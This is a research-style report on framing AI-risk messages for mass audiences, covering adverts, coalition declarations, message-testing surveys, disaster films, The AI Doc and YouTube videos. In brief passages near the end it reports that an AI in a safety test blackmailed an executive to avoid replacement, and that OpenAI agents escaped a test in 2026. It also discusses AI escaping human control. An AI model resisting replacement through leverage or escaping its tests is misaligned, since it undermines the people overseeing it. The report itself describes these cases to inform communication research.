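The adverts "Hands" and "Wisdom" last 60 seconds each. Between them they show children riding bikes and playing guitar, farmers running their hands over wheat, and carpenters cutting wood. In "Hands", a narrator says that "our hands built America" and that no machine can be proud of its work or bring up a son to be good. In "Wisdom", the narrator wonders whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, coaches and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves. An unnamed narrator is the only speaker, and neither advert uses a scientist, politician or celebrity.

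The campaign's best-known supporter is Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III. In the press release, she said that people urgently need to put AI "back under human control". The advert wording that the institute and reporters published doesn't go that far, and it never mentions superintelligence, extinction or an AI system that people can't stop.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, went further in an interview with Cardinal & Pine. He argued that companies are designing AI to replace people in their jobs and also "as companions, as therapists, as lovers", that the danger extends to the whole human race, and that there may be only a year or two to bring it under control. He wants AI systems to go through outside testing before release, as drugs do. The adverts leave out the most alarming parts of this argument, and a viewer who sees only "Hands" cannot tell that its makers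 worry about anything beyond work and upbringing.

The Future of Life Institute's home page has the same split. Its headline is "Fighting for a human future", while its description for search engines still says the institute works on "reducing extreme risks".

The human framing leads naturally to AI safety because it is about replacement. Advanced AI would by definition be able to replace people at most tasks, including making decisions. A script could start with a chatbot that replaces a friend, which is about as far as the adverts go, then move to software that replaces a manager, and finally to systems that make the decisions governments make now.

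Neither the institute's announcements nor the press coverage includes any measurement of the adverts' effect on viewers. The institute could have measured this by choosing half of the media markets in each state at random, advertising only there, and surveying people in both halves. Without such a comparison, later polls from the five states won't show whether the adverts had an effect, because concern was already rising nationwide. A new state law wouldn't show this either, since legislators in several of the states were considering AI bills before the adverts began.

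#### Companies use the theme too

Within months, AI companies were using similar language. Marketing Brew's *Amid growing AI distrust, humanity takes a front seat in advertising* describes a 90-second advert for Anthropic's Claude, in which a voice wonders what work will mean if AI takes almost all the jobs. The advert includes the question "What if we started to be more human again?" near the end. In a Meta advert from July, the narrator says the company is "doubling down" on people. Etsy, Heineken and Polaroid have run campaigns about the human touch or getting off devices. Two drinks brands, Liquid Death and Garage Beer, made a musical satire that invites viewers to "save humanity" by posting their urine to cool data centres.

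So "human" may be going the way of "safety", a word that both critics and companies use about themselves. Someone who sees the institute's advert and Anthropic's in the same evening could easily take them for the same message. The main difference is that the institute asks for regulation, and it does so in the last two words on the screen, which many viewers won't reach. (AI companies' supporters also pay online creators to make their case, which is a matter for the section on online video.)

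### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March the institute and a large coalition published a statement of principles. According to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), the groups wrote it at a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its 33 principles fall under five headings, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power and protecting the human experience. Among other things, the coalition opposes legal personhood for AI and wants labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, as well as criminal liability for executives responsible for certain severe harms.

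The endorsers disagree about almost everything else. They include Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but also Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Institute for Family Studies signed along with the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent scientists to warn about losing control of AI, also endorsed it. The Declaration's own website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), also lists ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against building superintelligence.

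Actors took part mainly through their union, SAG-AFTRA, and the announcement doesn't name any individual actor. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the institute's separate October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. People sometimes confuse the two lists of signatories, but the superintelligence statement covers only advanced AI, while most of the Declaration's principles also apply to the chatbots people already use.

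The preamble contains all three framings. Joe Allen's *TIME Keeps on Slipping into the Future* quotes its account of a "race to replace", in which AI first replaces people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions". It then takes most jobs and decision-making roles, and power gathers in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The adverts don't connect everyday replacement to loss of control in this way. The preamble's range also helps explain how such different people could sign, since a family group can read it as a defence of parents, a union as a defence of jobs, and Bengio as a warning about machines that nobody can overrule.

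That breadth helps with lobbying but much less on a screen, because people scrolling through videos won't read 33 principles. The institute's polling gives some idea of which ones to pick. The most popular was "Humanity must remain in control of AI", with 83% agreement. A principle against companies using AI to exploit children or harm them through emotional attachment came second, with 77%.

Hardin gives no pollster, date or sample size for these figures. The 83% is believable, because AP-NORC found about the same share calling human control a high priority for government. But neither figure shows whether people had superintelligence or an ordinary chatbot in mind. Control's six-point lead over children doesn't mean it would make the better opening. In the MaxDiff test, children came out well ahead of existential risk.

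### Actors, writers and musicians

Creative workers have campaigned about AI for longer than most groups, and they are unusually good at getting attention. In March 2025 more than 400 people from film and music, including Ben Stiller and Paul McCartney, wrote to the White House to oppose the weaker copyright protection that OpenAI and Google had been seeking. That June a group of American authors asked publishers to promise never to release books written by machines. In January 2026 about 800 artists, writers and performers, including Scarlett Johansson, backed a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation".

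Some of these disputes combine the artists' framing with the human one. When a production company introduced Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress", in September 2025, SAG-AFTRA objected that the program had been trained on real performers' work without permission or payment, and that the character had no life experience to draw on. A licensing agreement could address the first objection but not the second.

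These campaigns all concerned consent, payment, credit and jobs rather than advanced AI, because unions bargain with studios. A studio can agree to pay for a digital copy of an actor's face, but it can't stop a technology company from building superintelligence.

Individual artists sometimes go further. Gordon-Levitt signed the superintelligence statement, and a few months later he joined members of Congress from both parties in Washington to talk about Section 230, the law that protects social media companies from liability for what users post. According to Combs, he accused the companies of putting profit before the public good "even when it comes to kids". His messages differ, so a fan who saw only the Washington appearance would have learned nothing about superintelligence.

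#### The copyright message in Britain

*What the UK public thinks about AI*, a 2026 report by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, has the best evidence on the artists' framing. YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults for it in November and December 2025. All of them took a dial test, using an on-screen slider to rate the persuasiveness of five recorded messages out of 100, and afterwards gave each message a considered rating. Dial tests usually have far fewer participants.

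The copyright message, which called for consent and payment before AI companies use people's work, had the highest overall score, 75.4. Its average rating rose 11.6 points in eight seconds at the line "that's not progress; it's robbery", the fastest rise in the test. The message about long-term risk, which called for keeping AI under human control and building safeguards now, had the lowest slider ratings at both the start and the end. It averaged 53.9 after ten seconds, compared with about 62 for each of the others, and ended at 66.1.

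Those first ten seconds matter most to a video maker, since that is when people swipe away. But the long-term control message scored much higher in people's considered ratings, and the most worried group in the survey rated it 77. It was also the vaguest warning, while the copyright message named a company and a particular victim. The test therefore doesn't show whether the subject or the quality of the writing made the difference. A fairer comparison would give the control message a culprit and a blunt line too.

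Liking the copyright message also doesn't show how people see advanced AI, and the two may even be in some tension. When the researchers asked people to explain AI to a friend in their own words, 8.2% described it in terms of fakery. One called it "something that looks and sounds real but isn't". The share was 14.9% among people aged 55 and over and 4.1% among those aged 18 to 24. The report suggests reaching this group with a message about corporate hype and snake oil.

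That may well raise support for regulation, but it would probably make superintelligence sound less plausible. Artists who call AI output "slop" also encourage that doubt. A presenter who mocks AI's bad drawings and then warns that AI may outdo everyone has to explain how both can be true, for instance by showing how much the drawings have improved in two years.

### FrameWorks and the definition that calmed people

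FrameWorks, a nonprofit that researches how advocates should talk about social problems, tested messages about AI on 8,255 Americans. It wants people to notice how AI systems repeat the biases in their data and to support rules against that. One of its main recommendations is to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are".

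In interviews and focus groups, some people first argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day "take over" human societies. After reading this definition, which says AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to describe it as a tool that people control.

The large sample makes this finding look firmer than it is. FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, published in May 2026, breaks the total down:

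| Method | Participants | When |
|---|---|---|
| Three survey experiments | 7,867 | July 2022 to March 2023 |
| Pilot survey | 250 | Before the experiments |
| Interviews, in two rounds | 100 | December 2022 and August 2024 |
| Focus groups | 36 | August 2023 |

The experiments asked about bias, policies, trust in government to reduce bias, and misconceptions such as the idea that AI can do everything without humans, but none of the survey questions in the supplement covers fear of a takeover. The finding about takeover fears comes from the focus groups and interviews. Only the second round of interviews used texts with the sentence about consciousness, so the finding rests on at most 86 people. Every text in that round included the sentence, so no one in that round read a version without it for comparison.

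In the experiments, some people read about the humans who choose data, write programs and check results. Their agreement that AI doesn't need humans was about 4% to 6% lower than in the group that read nothing. This is a modest difference, and the experiments ended within months of ChatGPT's release.

#### Success for one campaign, failure for another

FrameWorks Institute counts the calming effect as a success because it wants people to go on to think about problems such as police software that uses past arrest rates to decide where to send patrols. Neighbourhoods that the police have watched too closely have more arrests, so the software sends more officers there. An audience picturing a robot uprising is unlikely to think of this. People who see AI as an independent force may also conclude that voters have nothing to decide. In the focus groups, the definition seemed to give people a sense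 that humans could choose how to use AI.

For advocates worried about advanced AI, the same result is a failure. The definition reduced the concern they want to raise by leading people to infer, mistakenly, that AI can't take over because it isn't conscious. An AI system wouldn't need awareness to escape human control, just as a chess program doesn't need it to beat nearly everyone who plays it. Researchers dispute the reassuring thought that humans are in control.

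FrameWorks' case for pushing existential fears into the background depends on those fears distracting people from present harms. The much larger University of Zurich experiments found no such effect, so FrameWorks may be giving up concern about advanced AI without gaining much for its own cause. Its stronger argument is about agency, because frightened people who think nobody can do anything are unlikely to act for either side.

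The findings also raise a problem for "Protect What's Human". FrameWorks found that Americans already see AI and humanity as opponents, so the human framing matches how many viewers think. FrameWorks considers this way of thinking a bad habit because it obscures the role of the people who design and sell the systems. The narrator's remarks about what a machine can't do, such as take pride in its work, also resemble the definition that calmed people down. Some viewers may conclude that a machine with so little inner life can't be much of a threat. Nobody has tested this, and the advert's emotional tone could easily outweigh any such effect.

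A script might avoid both problems with a line such as "AI doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. People are building it, and they don't yet know how to control it." It keeps human responsibility in view and corrects the inference instead of encouraging it. It too would need testing. (Engagious's dial tests from 2026 did include the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and its score belongs with the evidence on carry-over.)

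### Billionaires and the voters of two parties

FrameWorks also found some support for naming the powerful. In its tests, reading that AI "echoes" the biases of society barely changed people's understanding that biased AI can cause harm (a rise of 1.75% over the group that read nothing). Reading that AI echoes the interests of people in power raised it by 6.5%, which was statistically significant, though the outcome was still about bias. FrameWorks tested two more direct messages, that the system is "rigged" for the wealthy or for corporations, but its published graphs leave them out.

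In Britain, resentment of the wealthy is already part of how people see AI. *What the UK public thinks about AI* found that 68% of adults expect it mainly to benefit the richest households and corporations, while 10% expect it to benefit the working or middle class. It also reports that, of the framings tested, only a message against billionaire tech power appealed to supporters of both the Green Party, on the left, and Reform UK, on the populist right.

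The numbers behind the claim come from one question, which asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth.

| Party people intended to vote for | Chose supporting business | Chose reining in billionaires | Lead for reining in billionaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | 34% | 55% | 21 points |
| Conservative | 49% | 47% | −2 points |
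| Labour | 31% | 62% | 31 points |
| Green | 6% | 90% | 84 points |

The Reform result is unlikely to be sampling error. About 23% of the sample, some 640 people, intended to vote Reform, so the margin of error is around four points, and the billionaire option leads by 21. But neither option mentions AI, so the question measures only what people think of billionaires, and the researchers recommend the answer as a way to talk about AI. It is reasonable to guess that the feeling would carry over, especially given the 68% figure, but the survey didn't show one group an anti-billionaire argument about AI and compare their responses with another group's.

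The claim that no other framing bridges the divide is also doubtful. In the dial test, a message calling for an independent regulator with power to switch off unsafe systems ended with nearly the same score in every group. The group most inclined towards Reform finished at 72.1, compared with an average of 72.2 for the whole sample. That message was about AI itself, and its remedy could also apply to advanced AI.

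Another part of the survey comes closer to testing the corporate-power framing. The researchers randomly assigned people to a neutral question about AI regulation, a version about dependence on American technology, or a version about competition with China. They report that the version about American technology raised support for regulation by ten points and the version about China raised it by two. British viewers seem to respond to the idea that foreign companies are in charge. An American scriptwriter can't use that framing, and even in Britain it could lead viewers to want a British superintelligence instead of none.

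The researchers also compared an argument about wealth with one about "takeover", each against a case for innovation. Both did well, and takeover did slightly better among the most populist groups. This is one of the few hints that a message about loss of control might appeal to the people most angry about billionaires. The description is too brief to tell whether these groups feared a takeover by machines or by companies, and many of their members may not have distinguished between the two.

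The case for naming a culprit rests partly on focus groups. The lead author used transcripts from 48 people to trace how each person moved from a concrete subject to a feeling and then to a value. People who talked about "the rich and powerful" tended to demand action, while those who talked about AI itself tended to feel dread and give up. But the author had used the same transcripts to sort people into "activated" and "resigned", so the pattern is partly a product of the sorting. Still, it fits with the experiments in which news of AI destroying jobs made people less willing to engage politically.

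Ekō's petition is one of the few corporate-power messages that also mentions advanced AI. It asks lawmakers to protect humanity from "runaway AI", so people who sign because they dislike billionaires will also come across that concern. Its focus on Elon Musk may not suit a politically mixed audience. In the British survey, 44% of Reform voters had a favourable view of him, compared with 3% of Green voters. Supporters of the two parties did agree on a question that didn't name anyone.

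## Fiction and documentary film as carriers of a framing

Most of the messages tested so far take less than a minute to read or hear. A film-maker has up to two hours with an audience that chose to watch, and can spend much of that time on characters and very little on claims. That should help with advanced AI, which takes some explaining and which few people can picture. But Hollywood has made films about dangerous machines for decades, so audiences for a warning about advanced AI have already watched a version of the story.

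### How a story persuades

In influential experiments published in 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Participants then rated how absorbed they had been, which Green and Brock called "transportation". They also answered questions about things the story implied without arguing for them, such as how common such attacks are and whether psychiatric patients should have less freedom. The more absorbed readers had been, the more closely their beliefs matched the story. Whether the researchers labelled the story fact or fiction made little difference.

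Absorption in a story probably persuades partly by leaving less attention for objections. People who hear "companies can't control what they're building" can immediately think of a counter-argument, but viewers watching a mother search for her missing son are busy wondering where he is and would have to stop following the story to argue with it. In Green and Brock's experiments, the most absorbed readers marked fewer passages as ringing false. Viewers who identify with a character also share that character's fears for a while, which may help make up for the fact that nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

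The researchers mostly measured how absorbed readers were instead of causing the absorption, so people who already thought malls were dangerous may have found the story more gripping. The example is also a warning to advocates, because a film-maker can spread a false belief about AI in the same way that one murder in one story gave some readers harsher views of psychiatric patients.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found modest effects. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard reported in 2016 that people who read or watched a story moved closer to its beliefs, attitudes and intentions than people who got no story. The correlations were 0.17 to 0.19, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. Simon Zebregs and colleagues found in 2015 that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more effect on intentions. The biggest advantage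 of a story for an entertainment audience may be that people keep watching or reading, which these experiments can't measure.

### *The Day After*

Advocates who want a film to do for AI what an earlier film did for nuclear weapons usually mean *The Day After*, which the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. It follows ordinary families in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear strike, and by the end most of the main characters are dead or dying. Nicholas Meyer, the director, said he wanted to reach the viewer who was waiting for a rerun of the light comedy *The Flying Nun*. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023), an essay by the child of the ABC executive who had the idea for the film, puts the audience at 100 million out of about 234 million Americans.

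Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial effects on the salience of nuclear war, how likely people thought it was and how they felt about it. Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched, so Schofield and Pavelchak attribute them to the publicity as well as the film.

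People felt less able to do anything about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and had less desire to survive it. Yet they were more likely than before to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they were viewers. Fear seems to have strengthened their intention to act while weakening their belief that acting would help.

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) found much smaller effects. They telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* on the evening it aired, and looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not shift much, and no new movement appeared. Unexpectedly, support for President Reagan rose, although the film seemed to criticise his policies.

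These results conflict less than they appear to. Crossen and colleagues took their first measurement a few hours before the film, after weeks of controversy, so it already included any effect of that controversy. Schofield and Pavelchak point out that polls reporting little effect had concentrated on government policy, whereas their own survey covered feelings, expectations and intentions. But their design may overstate the film's effect, because the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and a before-and-after survey can't separate that news from the film.

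There was no lasting surge of fear either. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, averaged American polls by year and found that the share of respondents who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable peaked at 40% in 1982, the year before the film, and was 39% in 1983 and 23% by 1991. Pollsters asked about different time spans, so small changes between years mean little, but a large effect should still be visible.

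Powell also cites a study of American high-school seniors. Those who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics. Those who expected humanity to be wiped out tended to be less interested in government and to distrust institutions. The study can't show whether the students' outlook on the future or their political attitudes came first, but a film-maker who wants political action has some reason to worry the audience without making them certain of doom.

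The film may have mattered most through its effect on Reagan, who watched it more than a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". According to The Bulwark, he later acknowledged in his autobiography that it helped put him on the path to the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. People don't always report accurately what changed their minds, and in the same diary entry he concluded that America must do all it can to have a deterrent. Anti-nuclear campaigners had hoped that viewers would conclude the opposite.

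### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Researchers studied a later disaster film, *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), more closely. In it, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on a new ice age almost at once. For *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned filmgoers in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw the film. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) did the same in six German cities for *Double Impact*. In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz used national surveys to compare viewers with people who had not seen the film, work he recalls in an essay also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*.

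| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 301 filmgoers | 1,118 filmgoers | National samples of viewers and non-viewers |
| Comparison | Before and after the film | Before and after the film | Viewers with non-viewers, three weeks after release |
| Concern | Rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | No comparable question | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers |
| Belief | Expecting climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 | "Very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% | Viewers more convinced that climate change was real |

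The British audience is a good example of an entertainment audience. Three quarters came because they liked the trailer, and only 5% because they were interested in climate or environmental films. Average concern rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned.

Meanwhile, filmgoers in both Britain and Germany became less sure that climate change would happen. Reusswig and colleagues had expected the reverse. They think people arrived expecting slow warming, saw a sudden freeze, and thought something like "if this is climate change, I'm not so sure it will happen". Only about a tenth called the film pure fiction. Most viewers thought it exaggerated something real, but couldn't tell where the exaggeration began. One Norwich viewer said the film would have had a stronger impact if they had known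 how scientific it was.

Viewers also remembered the plot better than the cause. When Lowe and colleagues asked them what had caused the sudden change in the film, 83% named fresh water flowing into the Atlantic and 30% named greenhouse gases.

The American results look most encouraging, but viewers had chosen to see the film. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographics and politics, but viewers and non-viewers may have differed in other ways. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, the national rise would be around one point, because only about a tenth of Americans saw it in cinemas. His original paper, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), reports that both viewers and non-viewers were more ready to express concern about global warming than to say they actively worried about it. He thinks this helps explain why the issue ranked low among national priorities, and the same could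 be true of AI.

Some of the effects lasted at least a month. German researchers telephoned 149 of the filmgoers about four weeks later and could compare 99 people's answers about the probability of climate change with their earlier ones. Of those 99, 48 had thought climate change very probable before the film, 30 thought so immediately afterwards, and 33 thought so when telephoned. In Norwich, 11 people came to discussion groups a month later. One compared the film to a horror film that had left him planning for zombies, and another said that the feelings fade as you get on with daily life.

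In Norwich, 44% of viewers said they would try to do more for the climate, but only 2.7% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. In the discussion groups, the usual change was more recycling. Someone worried about advanced AI has no equivalent of recycling, so a film about AI would have to direct viewers to politics more deliberately.

### Whether *The Day After* depended on Hiroshima

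Trippenbach and colleagues advise against leading with extinction, but *The Day After*, a film about nuclear annihilation, seems to have worked. They argue that viewers in 1983 could connect it to something real. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that connection was essential, the film is a poor model for one about AI.

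Many viewers already feared nuclear war before they saw the film. In a Gallup poll from the time of the broadcast, which The Bulwark cites, 40% of Americans thought a nuclear war likely within ten years, and 69% thought they would have a poor chance of surviving one. Powell quotes a Denver teacher who said her students went into the film with a tremendous fear of nuclear war and came out with the same feeling.

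But few of the bombed cities were American, and more than half of the Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war. Most of the audience knew about nuclear destruction second-hand, from photographs, lessons and other films, and people can learn about AI second-hand too. Trippenbach and colleagues don't compare viewers who knew more about Hiroshima with those who knew less, so their argument is an interpretation of history rather than a finding.

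*The Day After Tomorrow* is a rough test of this idea. Nobody had lived through a sudden ice age, yet the film's viewers became more concerned about climate change, so people don't need a precedent to worry, though they may need one to believe the danger is real. Viewers of *The Day After* already knew that nuclear weapons worked, while many left *The Day After Tomorrow* less sure that the danger was real. Hiroshima probably mattered more as proof than as a memory. An AI film-maker therefore has to find some other proof, such as the OpenAI agents' escape from a test in 2026, though a hacked company is much weaker proof than a destroyed city.

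There are better reasons not to expect a repeat. Few films can now reach four in ten people in a country on one night. The anti-nuclear movement also already had local branches, which held viewing parties and vigils, and a simple demand that both superpowers stop building more weapons.

### *An Inconvenient Truth* and *The Age of Stupid*

Documentary-makers have a different problem, because their audiences usually agree with them already. Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), a film of his lecture on climate change, took about $20 million in American cinemas in its first two months. *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) studied separate groups of filmgoers and students. Watching the film raised all three measures in the title, but the students' willingness to act straight after the film did not necessarily lead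 to action a month later. In a British experiment with selected clips, which The Conversation describes, people felt more able to do something about climate change after watching, whereas people felt less able to after watching *The Day After*.

*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) measured behaviour using sales records rather than a survey. It compared a charity's sales of carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects that cut emissions, in areas within 10 miles of a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* and in areas further away. Purchases in the two groups followed similar trends before the film's release. In the two months after it, purchases in the nearer areas rose by 50% relative to the others, but the difference had gone by the third month. The offsets covered a year, and there was little sign that the new buyers renewed them.

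The 50% rise in offset purchases over two months after Gore's film is the strongest evidence here that a film made people do something. The charity sold an average of about 500 offsets a month, so the rise probably amounted to only a few hundred extra purchases. The film showed Gore's specific suggestions, such as changing a light bulb, only during the credits.

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) is closer to a possible AI film because it mixes fiction and documentary. An old man in the ruined world of 2055 watches real footage from 2008 and asks why people didn't save themselves. In *Lights, camera … action?*, Howell (2011) surveyed 241 viewers in Edinburgh before and after the film, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. Right after the film, they felt more motivated and more able to act. Both gains had disappeared by the follow-up, although some people reported having changed their behaviour.

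Her audience had little room to become more concerned. Before the film, 82% were already very concerned about climate change, and 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it. A film-maker who wants to reach people who aren't worried yet would learn very little from an audience like this.

### *The AI Doc*

The main recent attempt to bring AI risk to cinemas is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in the United States on 27 March 2026. Its producers include people behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which won the Oscar for best picture, and *Navalny*, which won the documentary award. Daniel Roher, who directed *Navalny*, made the film with Charlie Tyrell. The distributor, Focus Features, promotes it on its page for the film as the story of a father-to-be trying to understand "all this AI insanity".

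*"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) describes a documentary that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival. The filmmaker, Roher, is about to have his first child and wants to know what kind of world the child will live in. He interviews more than 40 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some foresee catastrophe and others a golden age. The film also covers suicides linked to chatbots, deepfake abuse and data centres, and uses animation and jokes to keep the material watchable.

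Roher told the audience that his documentary was "really a film about my family", and this framing helps in three ways. Roher doesn't understand AI at the start, so he can ask a viewer's questions without seeming to lecture. A child's lifetime makes the future matter without a forecast of when anything will happen. Viewers can also follow a nervous father for 104 minutes more easily than they can follow an argument about control.

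But the framing leaves open what viewers should conclude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also expecting a child, and says in the film that he isn't scared. Another interviewee says there has never been a better time to have a child. A worried parent may leave the film reassured, particularly since the title encourages people to be both apocalyptic and optimistic.

#### Box office and reviews

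The Numbers, a site that tracks ticket sales, reports that *The AI Doc* opened in 786 cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend. Its total was $1,271,825 after two weeks, and it became available to watch at home on 14 April. At $11 or $12 a ticket, roughly 110,000 people saw it in those two weeks, or about one American adult in 2,400. Documentaries rarely do well in cinemas, but there are exceptions. *Melania*, about the First Lady, opened with $7 million earlier in the year, which Fortune (2026) calls the best opening for a documentary in 14 years, excluding concert films.

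On Rotten Tomatoes, 89% of 53 critics reviewed *The AI Doc* favourably, as did 87% of the ticket-buyers who rated it. Those ticket-buyers had chosen a documentary about AI, so their ratings can't predict what someone who came for a superhero film would think. Sales and ratings don't measure whether anyone left more worried, or worried about anything new. Cinema sales also leave out everyone who watched at home, who may well be the larger audience.

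The weakest point of *The AI Doc* may be what it leaves viewers to do. Silverstein reports that it ends by asking what we are going to do about all this, and the synopsis on The Numbers promises a "call to attention". That is a reasonable aim for a film, but attention doesn't last. Research that Leiserowitz co-wrote found that traffic to websites about global warming was higher from 10 days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* to 19 days after it. Some organisations put up their pages only on the release date and missed the first week of interest. *The AI Doc* spent 18 days in cinemas before its home release, so a campaign group that began planning after the opening weekend would have missed most of that period.

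#### The hype criticism

The objection that warnings about AI advertise the companies' products applies to this film too. Its optimists and pessimists agree that AI is immensely powerful, so viewers who hear only those two camps may conclude that nobody doubts it. The objection is stronger here than against MIRI, because Roher features the companies' own chief executives prominently.

The sections on suicides and deepfakes partly answer this, since no company would choose to advertise them. Interviewing the executives is also fair journalism, and Silverstein writes that the Sundance audience reacted to Altman's answer with something between a laugh and a gasp. AI really has become much more capable, so a film that treated it as a fad would mislead people more. The better criticism concerns detail. Silverstein's review mentions an AI that blackmailed a chief executive because it "feared" it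 would be replaced. This probably refers to Anthropic's 2025 safety tests, in which researchers gave AI models an invented company and emails. A viewer who remembers the blackmail but not that it happened in a test has learned something false, much like the viewers who remembered fresh water but forgot greenhouse gases.

### The picture people already have

People who hear about advanced AI often think of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and some focus groups bring up science fiction without being prompted. Presenters therefore don't have to explain that machines might turn against their makers, an idea that would have seemed very strange without a century of fiction about it.

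The picture that films give people is too specific. The German filmgoers became less sure about climate change after seeing a version of it that didn't match what they knew. Similarly, a listener warned about AI systems escaping human control may picture a metal skeleton with a gun, correctly judge that unlikely, and judge the warning unlikely too. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about this effect but don't test it. The earlier research on science-fiction viewing and support for AI found a link only under certain conditions, and few people who rejected the 2023 extinction statement gave science fiction as their reason, so films probably affect what people imagine more than whether they worry.

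A presenter can address the film image of AI directly: "You've seen the film where the robots attack. The AI we're talking about is software that already has access to email and bank accounts, and the people who built it can't always predict what it will do." This takes about ten seconds and separates the fiction from the real concern, a distinction the Norwich filmgoers wanted. The *AI 2027* scenario, later the basis of a popular online video, goes further and replaces the film plot with a dated sequence of events.

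Fiction has sometimes reached powerful people when argument had not. In June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to The Bulwark, he then asked his security officials whether this could happen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Forty years later, the Associated Press reported that President Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI before he signed an executive order on AI. An aide said the film had given him plenty more to worry about. Both presidents had experts to ask afterwards, which most viewers don't.

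*WarGames* (1983) illustrates loss of control better than *The Terminator*. Its computer has no body and doesn't hate people. It has been told to win a war game and doesn't distinguish the game from a real war, and its operators have trouble stopping it. Audiences followed that plot without a lecture on AI, so a scriptwriter can show loss of control and keep people watching without killer robots.

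## Online video, paid creators and trust in the messenger

*The AI Doc* sold roughly 110,000 cinema tickets in its first two weeks. A YouTube video about advanced AI, the first major release from a new channel, had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025. Entertainment audiences are probably most likely to come across the subject through online video, and YouTube gives creators detailed figures on how long people watch. Those figures measure attention, and advocates have so far had little success using them to measure persuasion.

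### Two videos from one channel

The channel is AI in Context, which belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that tackle large problems. In the first video the host, Aric Floyd, retells the *AI 2027* scenario. The second covers the episode in July 2025 when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. 80,000 Hours published the costs and results of both videos that December:

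| | *AI 2027* | "MechaHitler" |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Total cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | About $0.40 |

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. It credits many things for the result, including the story, the presenter, the cinematic look and a strong opening. Floyd used to act, and the director, Phoebe Brooks, came from film.

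The topic is a more likely reason than the presenter or the production for one video doing three times as well as the other, since both had the same host and style, and the second cost more. The BBC World Service also had an unusually successful video about *AI 2027*, and the YouTuber Mithuna's video about it did about eight times as well as her videos usually do. Those videos had different presenters and budgets, so the scenario seems to attract viewers.

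The team also suspects that people shared the first video more. Links from outside YouTube brought it about 356,000 views (4% of its total), compared with 30,000 (1.1%) for "MechaHitler". That difference is a small part of the 6.2 million gap in views between the videos, although early sharing may have led YouTube to recommend the first one more widely. A recommendation from Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, produced no visible jump in views for "MechaHitler".

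Titles and thumbnails take a lot of work. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes dozens of variations for each video, most of them made after launch. YouTube lets creators test versions against one another on real viewers, but the tests can only find the version that gets the most attention.

#### Stories, arguments and complaints

The team began with a story because it thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend on viewers already trusting the channel. One critic had the opposite intuition, that a detailed set of predictions requires more trust than an argument with stated assumptions, because viewers can check the argument for themselves.

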